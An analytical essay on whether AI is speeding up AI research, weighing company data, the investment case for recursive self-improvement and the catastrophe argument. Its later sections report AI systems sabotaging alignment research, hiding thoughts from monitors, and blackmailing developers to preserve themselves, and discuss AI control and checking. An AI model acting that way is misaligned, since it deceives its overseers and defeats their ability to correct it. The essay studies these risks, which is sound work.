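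Other OpenAI figures measure effort and give little information about results. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, but nobody knows how many of those agent workdays a good researcher would have considered worth having. The median researcher's daily use of AI rose from more than $600 at list prices in August to $2,400 in October.

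### Choosing hypotheses and giving up on dead ends

In both benchmarks and delegated tasks, a person has already decided what the problem is. Most benchmarks also have answers that a computer can check, so Salvaggio's doubt about recent gains applies to them. Models are also reaching the limits of what the tests can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. Todd had already estimated that Mythos could manage tasks of around 40 hours, when the longest task in METR's benchmark took 30.

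The test of unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio cites covered open-ended research, which most benchmarks leave out. The papers were submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and because they were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents chose poor hypotheses and persisted with approaches that were not working. The papers' authors graded the agents and may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. The test also dates from the summer, so newer models might do better. Still, it is the most direct evidence about open-ended research, and it is evidence against the loop.

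Anthropic has two results that point the other way. In one, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could use the score to find out quickly when an idea had failed. The agents in the NeurIPS test had to judge this for themselves. The Anthropic agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

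In the other, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026, so models seem to be getting better at spotting wrong turns. But the researchers had chosen badly at these moments. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

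How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a laboratory could go much faster with people supplying the judgement and agents doing the rest. That is a reasonable account of the present speed-up, but it works less well for a closed loop, where nobody would tell the agents that an approach is a dead end. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

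### Better algorithms and more compute

Even agents with excellent judgement would need chips for their experiments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of that figure have typically been too high.

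The two statements are compatible, because a laboratory uses compute both to train its models and to run the experiments that find better ways of training them. The first is a reason to think a loop could work on a fixed stock of chips, since most past gains did not come from ever larger training runs. The second is a reason to doubt it, since the better algorithms came from experiments, and laboratories had more compute for experiments every year. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. Nobody has yet observed algorithms improving at this pace on a fixed stock of hardware, so Kaplan's first statement cannot show that the returns to research would stay above 1 under that condition.

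A small episode at OpenAI suggests how scarce chips are. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Improvements that help mainly at large scale, like the transformer, also make algorithmic progress harder to measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers to describe a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. Suppose a company adopts the design while its runs are small and measures the saving years later, when they are large. It will record a factor of 4, but most of that came from added compute and would not have appeared if its compute had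 stayed fixed. A company that measures every few months, at its current scale, avoids most of this error. Davidson guesses that companies measure this way, and concludes that the effect would probably not slow an explosion significantly. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Earlier that month OpenAI had already released one series of this general kind. It tracks pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The series covers 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.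 The result partly answers the objection about checkable benchmarks, because pretraining loss does not depend on the later training that can tune a model to them. The cause is still unclear, because larger training runs and better algorithms both lower the loss. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to be gains in compute efficiency.

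### The companies' interest in the result

Nearly all of this evidence began as company data, much of it from Anthropic as it prepared to go public. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its account of self-improvement during those preparations and urged an industry-wide pause at the same time. Investors will pay more for a company whose product helps build a better one. Anthropic also chose which measures to publish and, in some cases, used its own model as the judge. Its conclusions may still be right, but the figures it had least freedom to choose deserve more weight.

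AI companies may have reason to play down, as well as exaggerate, how much AI speeds up their research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document expressed less certainty and described it as plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

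### How far the data support the three claims

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research now has good support. METR's benchmark estimate and OpenAI's task results and loss series all indicate a speed-up, and METR checked the most obvious rival explanation against unpublished data. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. A factor a little under 2 is a fair central guess for one company on well-specified tasks, but the factor may well be lower for research as a whole, given how agents did on the NeurIPS questions.

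The acceleration claim is harder to test, because a single step up in the rate of progress looks much like the start of a continuing rise. Epoch AI found one such step in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code then, so the rate of progress can almost double without AI doing the research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling is in addition to the earlier speed-up, but only the recent one could owe much to AI's own work. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tested several ways of fitting the trend and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, but could not determine a precise growth rate.

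The data would show an accelerating loop only if the rate rose repeatedly as the models improved, preferably at a laboratory whose compute was not growing quickly. The scores since October 2025 cover about a year, which is too short to show this. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of how much each index point adds to research productivity also counts against a self-sustaining loop for now. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's internal trend and concludes that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. This assumes that the methods that work for writing code will also work for choosing hypotheses, which is where the evidence is weakest.

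These measurements provide almost no evidence for or against the transformation claim. They come from inside two software-heavy companies where staff build the tools they use, experiments run on computers, and managers want the tools to work. A hospital or a building firm has none of these advantages, and speeding up AI research does not create them there.

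## The investment argument built on self-improvement

A laboratory that speeds up its own research doesn't automatically make its owners richer. Someone who invests in it because of recursive self-improvement (RSI) also has to believe several things about business. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI will soon do most AI research.
2. AI capability will then rise fast.
3. The laboratory in the lead at that point will keep its lead.
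4. Customers will pay enough for the resulting AI to repay the spending.
5. The laboratory's shareholders will receive the gains.

The first two claims restate the belief that the two camps supposedly share. Company data so far support a speed-up but don't show whether it will keep growing. The other claims concern competition, prices and ownership. Someone certain that an intelligence explosion is coming could reject all the others and choose not to invest in AI.

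Each premise depends on the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. An investor who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 17%. That can still be a good bet if success would pay many times the stake, but it is a bad one if the share price already reflects success.

### Who makes the argument

Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, made the argument at a conference in Berkeley in August 2026. He called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a "key part of the investment thesis", according to Efrati's article *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. The Next Web's version is slightly weaker, with RSI "becoming a key component" of the thesis. Efrati's headline goes further than either quotation, since RSI can be a key part of the thesis without being all of it. Sekhon knows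 how investors talk, having been chief scientist at the hedge fund Bridgewater, according to Lightsource, a company whose staff attended the session.

Sekhon also conceded that current AI revenues do not sustain the industry's capital spending, and he warned of a possible "air pocket", presumably a period when costs come due before the income arrives. Because current revenues fall short, his argument for investment depends on RSI.

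The purest example of the bet is Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up founded in early 2026 by Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. It raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Greycroft and GV, the venture fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round (SiliconANGLE, *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD, which both sell AI chips, also invested, AMD through its venture arm. The company's launch announcement calls recursively self-improving AI the fastest path to superintelligence (quoted in The Decoder, *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*).

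GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* argues that "AI is code, and now AI can code", and that once these two facts connect, the self-improvement loop can close. This argument supports only the first premise, and it is incomplete because writing code is only one part of AI research. Agents have so far been worse at choosing hypotheses than at writing code.

GV can invest without thinking the argument is probably right, though. If success would make Recursive worth $1 trillion, a chance of about one in two hundred justifies a price of $4.65 billion. The required chance might be one in fifty after allowing for years of waiting and the new shares the company would have to sell. Venture funds make many such bets and expect most to fail, so a large funding round shows that investors take RSI seriously, but not that they expect it.

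Leopold Aschenbrenner had set out much of the argument two years earlier. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He thought hundreds of millions of automated researchers could then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and he expected companies to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He started an investment firm with the same name as the essay. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

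The essay gives reasons to doubt the later premises. Aschenbrenner complained that the laboratories guarded their secrets badly, which would let a rival copy a leader's work. He also expected the United States government to take charge of some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which might leave private shareholders with little say over the result. His fund's reported holdings fit these doubts. It owned stakes in a few start-ups, including Anthropic, but also shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, which make money as long as the laboratories keep building, whichever one wins. The 47% gain is weak evidence about RSI, because heavy spending on ordinary AI products also raises the price of those shares.

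### Keeping the lead

So far, leads in AI have lasted only months. In *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer who used to work at Goldman Sachs, writes that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI "for now". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he thinks Anthropic was already struggling against OpenAI and others by the third quarter because its models had become less attractive in practice. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change companies. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, recently left to lead work on RSI at OpenAI. If every advantage disappears within a year, the first company to automate its research may have one good year and then face the same competition as before.

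Believers in the loop reply that a few months will be worth much more once progress accelerates. When Recursive signed a cloud-computing deal with Amazon (2026), Socher said "that advantage will compound" as the research loops run on their own. USVC's *Investing in Recursive*, another investor's account, predicts more boldly that the first team to get there will determine what AI can do for medicine, energy and materials science.

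In the growth model, whether this reply works depends on the returns to research (r). If a rival is always six months behind and software efficiency first doubles in 12 months, as in the worked example, the leader's software starts out about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. By the tenth doubling, the same delay gives the leader an advantage of about 3 times if r is 1.2, but only about 1.1 times if r is 0.8. A fixed delay therefore produces a widening gap when returns are high, but the gap closes when they are low, even though AI is doing all the research at both companies.

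The calculation assumes that the rival stays exactly six months behind. A leader could try to lengthen the delay by using its best model only for its own research, or by keeping its methods secret, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's assessment. But a rival could shorten the delay by stealing or rediscovering a method, and one with many more chips could start later and still overtake the leader if experiments are the bottleneck. The reply gives a good reason to expect larger leads under fast acceleration, but a much weaker reason to expect today's leader to hold one, since nobody knows who will be ahead when the acceleration starts.

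### Getting customers to pay

Even a laboratory that stays ahead has to sell its models for more than they cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If competition keeps prices close to costs, work that earns a laboratory $1,000 this year will earn it about $77 next year, and the laboratory would have to sell about 13 times as much of that work to keep its revenue the same.

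Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, argues that AI risks becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly by price. She points out that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, a large amount for a product that is supposed to need little marketing.

Faster self-improvement could make the problem worse. A laboratory spends heavily to develop a model and then has a limited time to earn the money back before someone offers the same ability for much less. If capability rises faster, that time gets shorter, so an investor who hopes for an intelligence explosion should also expect each product to become obsolete sooner.

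The best reply is that customers buy the most useful model they can afford, not a fixed benchmark score, and falling costs lead them to use AI for work that was too expensive before. Anthropic's sales fit this account so far. Its revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while a given level of ability became far cheaper, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Better algorithms also don't make a data centre worthless, because the same chips can run the newer model and do more with it.

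But twelvefold growth can't continue for long, and revenue rose only 47% from the second quarter to the third. Whether customers will keep paying for frontier models depends on how much of their work needs them. A chemist with an unsolved problem will probably want the best model available, but a firm that wants its invoices sorted will use a cheaper one as soon as it is good enough. Customers may also take a long time to make use of new models. MBI Deep Dives' *How would we know if market were "AGI" pilled?* quotes an OpenAI post in which the company calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". If customers are still learning to use last year's model, a laboratory may struggle to charge them extra for a much better one.

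### Who receives the gains

Even if a laboratory earns a great deal of money, its suppliers have a claim on much of it before its shareholders do. Recursive has committed to a multi-year, $410 million agreement with Amazon, equal to 63% of its $650 million funding round. The chip companies that invested in Recursive may get some of their money back through sales to the company, which makes the investment safer for them than for other investors.

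Google is even better placed, because it can gain from RSI without knowing which laboratory will achieve it. It has its own laboratory, and Alphabet's venture fund owns part of Recursive. Google also supplies money and computing power to Discovery Loop, a start-up that, according to Axios, plans to use an automated research system first on its own AI designs. Some laboratories will pay Google for computing even if they don't achieve RSI, and Rijo puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion.

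Customers may take another large share through low prices. Governments could also take a large share by taxing profits or seizing control of a technology they consider vital to national security. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks that Anthropic describes to investors.

A shareholder can answer that a small share of an enormous sum is still enormous. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, a company that kept 2% as profit would earn $200 billion a year. This reply is sound only if the company keeps some pricing power. Under fierce competition, its profit could be close to zero even if the public gained enormously, as happened with many airlines. The fifth premise therefore depends heavily on the third, and an investor who doubts that a leader can stay ahead should also doubt the fifth.

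### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell its shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) deserves a closer reading than a conference remark or a venture fund's announcement, because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements to investors.

Anthropic calls automated research "closing the loop". Its paper *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage, dated "20XX?", in which Claude builds and trains its own successors. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing at length, concludes that closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

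This is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and the sentences reporters quote from the filing are narrower. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Rijo quotes an amendment of 2 November in which Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Both sentences support the first premise, and the one from the amendment also partly supports the second premise. Anthropic does not claim in either sentence that it would fail without automated research, and both come from its account of its risks.

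If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the claim is also less encouraging for shareholders than it first sounds. For a company that must automate its research to survive, automation is a cost of staying in business. Suppose four laboratories automate their research within a few months of one another. Each then has much better models but has to match the others' prices. All four would have needed the automation, but it might not have made any of them especially profitable.

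Anthropic also warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. According to Nolan, risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Some of these risks follow directly from the plan to automate research. Misaligned models could introduce flaws into the training of later models. Models have become better at concealing their aims, so the company may become less able to measure alignment. Insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

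Readers disagree about how frank this warning is. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company trying to go public. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both reactions make sense, because the warning is extraordinary for a share offering but mild for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

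Lawyers also have a reason to include every risk they can think of, since a shareholder who has read a warning will find it harder to sue later. In September, Semafor's business writers were already wondering how Anthropic's lawyers would word this warning (*How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). The warning alone is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, and Amodei's own estimate is better evidence.

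A purely selfish small investor who reads such a warning has almost no financial reason to let the risk of extinction stop her from buying shares. Her purchase hardly changes that risk, and extinction would make her other savings worthless too. When she compares Anthropic with a supermarket chain, only the outcomes in which people survive affect her choice. She does have good reason to worry about a smaller disaster. If an AI system caused damage that no insurer could cover, Anthropic might go bankrupt while the supermarket chain carried on.

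Anthropic's structure could affect what shareholders receive. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz heads one part of his commentary "There Will Be No Dividends". If he is right, shareholders would have to make their money by selling their shares at a higher price.

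None of this prevents a good return, and shareholders have done very well at Meta and Alphabet, where founders also control the votes. But if the loop did close, Anthropic's directors could lawfully decide to slow down or to give away some of the benefits, and an outside investor who disagreed could do little except sell. An investor who bought at the $965 billion valuation that Garfinkle cites, gave the five-premise argument a 17% chance, and saw no other value in the company would need success to make it worth about $5.7 trillion to break even on average.

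### The ordinary case for investing

Most investors in an AI company see value in it beyond the prospect of self-improvement. The usual argument for investing is that people and firms already pay for AI models, that they will pay for more of them, and that revenue will eventually far exceed costs. This argument requires no prediction about self-improvement, and it might still hold even if AI took thirty years to change the economy.

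Anthropic has strong evidence for the sales part. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. The company also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much.

The costs are harder to interpret. In late October Parekh emphasised that revenue had begun to outrun the cost of compute. A week later Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, which alone was more than three times the loss. Anthropic's much larger net loss for the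 first half of the year, $80.7 billion, came from an accounting charge on convertible notes and is very weak evidence of whether selling Claude is a good business.

Garfinkle reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on compute for developing models in the first half of 2026, or about 60% of its revenue. Its operating loss in those six months was $693 million. Without that compute spending, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $9 billion.

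The main difficulty for the ordinary investment case is whether profit can be calculated without research spending. If that spending buys future growth, as a new factory does, the existing business is very profitable. If Anthropic must spend the money every year to stop customers from leaving for a better model, it is more like replacing worn-out machines, and the business only breaks even. Because rivals are only months behind, much of the spending is probably of the second kind. An ordinary investor therefore has to expect sales to grow faster than research spending. AI that makes research cheaper would help, but a modest, lasting speed-up would be enough without an intelligence explosion.

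Investors rarely publish their reasons, so which case they rely on has to be inferred. Recursive's backers seem to rely on self-improvement, because the company's purpose is to automate research. The analysts and advisers who write about Anthropic's shares mostly discuss ordinary business questions. In June PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells financial data, scored Anthropic's coming offering on matters such as the company's choice of suppliers after 2029 and the founders' control of votes. Ram Ahluwalia, the chief investment officer of Lumida Wealth, discussed the filing on his podcast with Parekh, and the summary in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, Part 2* (2026) began with the growth of Anthropic's products. Some holders may not have chosen between the two cases. At least 100 venture capital firms own part of Anthropic, and Garfinkle compares the company to an index fund for Silicon Valley.

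Prices can hint at why investors own the shares, because one weak quarter should matter much less to someone betting on self-improvement than to someone betting on sales. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the news of slower third-quarter growth lowered Anthropic's implied value by about 4%. That is a small fall for such a large slowdown, but he thinks traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period, so the fall is consistent with either reason for owning the shares.

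## The catastrophe argument built on self-improvement

A catastrophist can start from the same two predictions as someone who buys shares in a laboratory, and expect a disaster instead of a profit. In full, this argument also has five premises:

1. AI will soon do most AI research.
2. AI capability will then rise fast.
3. The resulting systems may pursue goals that nobody intended.
4. The speed of progress will leave people no time to find and correct this.
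5. The leading system will gain so large an advantage that nobody can undo the error.

The probabilities multiply here too. Someone who gives the first two premises 70% each and the other three 50% each should put the risk at about 6%. A catastrophist can doubt every premise and still be alarmed, because a 6% chance of extinction is a strong reason to act, even though a 6% chance of an ordinary profit would not be.

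Very high estimates are harder to reach this way. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues cite a list of published estimates that puts Yudkowsky above 95% and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, at 0%. To get 95% from five premises, someone has to assign each one a probability of about 99%. Anyone that confident probably thinks disaster could also happen even if some of the premises were false, and Yudkowsky's later work describes one way it could.

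### How much work speed does

Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, relies most on the speed of self-improvement. He argues that a self-improving AI could outgrow people's ability to react, so plans that rely on noticing misbehaviour and restraining the AI will probably fail. He also claims that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, that human values are too complicated to fit into a simple instruction, and that an AI can usually get more of whatever it wants by acquiring matter and energy and by keeping its goals unchanged. It could therefore destroy people without any hostility, because it has other uses for the resources that keep them alive.

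In this version, the fourth and fifth premises both rest on speed. Yudkowsky imagined a leading AI whose nearest rival is seven days behind. A late spurt of progress turns those seven days into a very large lead, and the leader can then shut down or restrict any competitor it likes. Such a spurt needs enormous returns to research. In the growth model with r at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 3.4 months, so a seven-day lead at that point puts the leader only about 5% ahead. Yudkowsky had no estimates of r, and he said he leaned towards a single runaway AI mostly because he expected the returns to be very large. He didn't treat catastrophe as certain, though. He thought it possible in principle to build an AI with stable, good preferences, and he concluded that larger returns make the outcome depend more on what people do beforehand.

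The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI developer Goertzel (2026) says the book packaged arguments that Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. Bostrom treats the speed of a takeoff as optimisation power, the effort and skill put into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. According to a set of reading notes, *Superintelligence 6*, he expected optimisation power to rise faster after a "crossover", when much of it comes from the AI itself, and he expected recalcitrance to fall. He therefore thought a fast or medium takeoff was likely but could not exclude a slow one. His expectation that recalcitrance would fall fits poorly with the later estimates of r, in which improvements get harder to find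 as software gets better.

Bostrom calls the fifth premise a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. His readers differ over how much it depends on speed. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* treats a rapid takeoff as his major argument for it, while a blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him as expecting the leader to gain it "even if the takeoff is not fast". Both readings are defensible, because by "fast" Bostrom means days at most. A nine-month takeoff would not be fast in his sense, yet a project several months ahead might finish before its rivals had properly begun. His argument therefore requires a quick takeoff, but one that can be much slower than the seven days in Yudkowsky's example.

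### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into a detailed story. A company called OpenBrain comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. Over the following year, OpenBrain's AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence. Staff notice that it seems to be sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

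The story has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, each generation of AI aligns the next to its own goals, and the AIs direct a huge build-up of robots and factories before killing almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and narrowly keeps control.

In this version people find the error but don't have enough time to correct it, partly because they are afraid of China. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that they tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The fourth premise therefore depends on rivalry as much as on speed, and a treaty could weaken it even if the technology could still advance just as fast. The same group drew that conclusion in July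 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The dates forecast by AI 2027's writers have moved later and then earlier. When the scenario was published in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Critics then found mistakes in the forecasting model. Fixing them moved one median forecast, for an AI that codes better than any person, from August 2027 to November 2029, as AI Futures Project acknowledged in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to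 about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the largest recent change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the AI-driven speed-up it implies, about 1.7 times, is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather use with no human researchers than employ the best human team without AI. The forecast depends heavily on METR's uncertain figure, and the model's recent large error makes it unreliable for predicting the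 next year.

These revisions mostly concern timelines. On takeoff speed, the AI Futures Project's August model gave somewhat lower odds of a very fast takeoff, because it now included the time needed to train a new model before anyone benefits from better methods. Before the latest updates, Lifland told AXRP that his median gap between an automated coder and superintelligence was two years, and that he saw about a one in five chance of a gap longer than ten. If the gap is ten years, the fourth premise looks much weaker, even if an automated coder arrives next spring.

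### The version that needs speed least

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focus mainly on the third premise. They argue that developers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, so nobody chooses what it ends up wanting, and nobody can tell what it wants by examining the numbers. They also argue that people get only one try, because nobody would survive to learn from a mistake with an AI strong enough to defeat humanity.

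None of this depends on how long the laboratories took. A superintelligence that arrived after thirty years of ordinary research would fit the argument just as well, unless researchers had used those years to learn how to control its goals. In the book's takeover story, as Conitzer describes it, the AI's thoughts drift into something like a different language, with different content, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts miss them. The AI then takes rather mundane actions. The fourth premise has changed from "no time to correct the error" to "no second attempt". The first premise becomes optional, since it doesn't matter who does the research, and this makes an estimate above 95% easier to understand, whether or not it is right.

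### Training values in gradually

The third premise can be challenged on practical grounds, because laboratories can develop an AI's values over several models. They train a model, watch how people use it, correct what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next one. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, good values might be well established before any model could resist correction. This gets some support from Yudkowsky's own view that an AI with good preferences will keep them as it improves, for the same reason that one with bad preferences will.

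Catastrophists reply that training rewards behaviour regardless of motive, so a model that behaves well because it cares about people earns the same reward as one that behaves well because it expects a test. Amadori and colleagues cite experiments in which models hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves, though present models are not capable enough to succeed. Gradual change can also make models worse. The models in *AI 2027* misbehave in scattered ways at first and only later acquire settled aims of their own. Once AI builds its own successors, faults can pass from one model to the next.

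The reply shows that gradual training could fail, which is all the premise requires. But that premise supports only the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible. Someone who thinks training has a 90% chance of working should multiply the probability they give the rest of the argument by 10%.

### Using AI to check AI

The fourth premise compares fast machines with people working unaided, but people will have fast machines too. Thousands of copies of a trusted model could test each new system, read its code and do alignment research as fast as the research that makes AI more capable. Checking work is also often easier than producing it, so a somewhat weaker model might be able to supervise a stronger one.

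Conitzer thinks some AI help with alignment research is a good idea but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". If AI does all the alignment research, then building that AI is the last alignment work people do, and they have to get it right without help. Human oversight may not fix this. Conitzer gives the example of a judge shown an opaque program's "high-risk" rating of a defendant. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple program, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that approves its successor. The AIs checking for a fault might also share it, as they do in *AI 2027*.

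Whether checking can work therefore depends a good deal on how much time there is, which is partly a choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he also asks laboratories to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, though his proposals may not provide that much time. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days, which by the same method of estimation would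 delay superintelligence by 37 days.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff many people use, now expects very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and also wants a pause.

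Requiring human authorisation would also slow an AI down. In Luuk's simulation of agents working in a digital domain, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps needed authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast. However, the simulated agent could not bypass authorisation, and a real one might try to.

So AI checkers could plausibly make the fourth premise false if the laboratories slow down enough to use them well. Nobody knows how long a delay would be enough, and estimates range from a year or two to many years.

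### Many systems in place of one

LeCun objects to the fifth premise. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, compares him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that an existential disaster allows no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present AI can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

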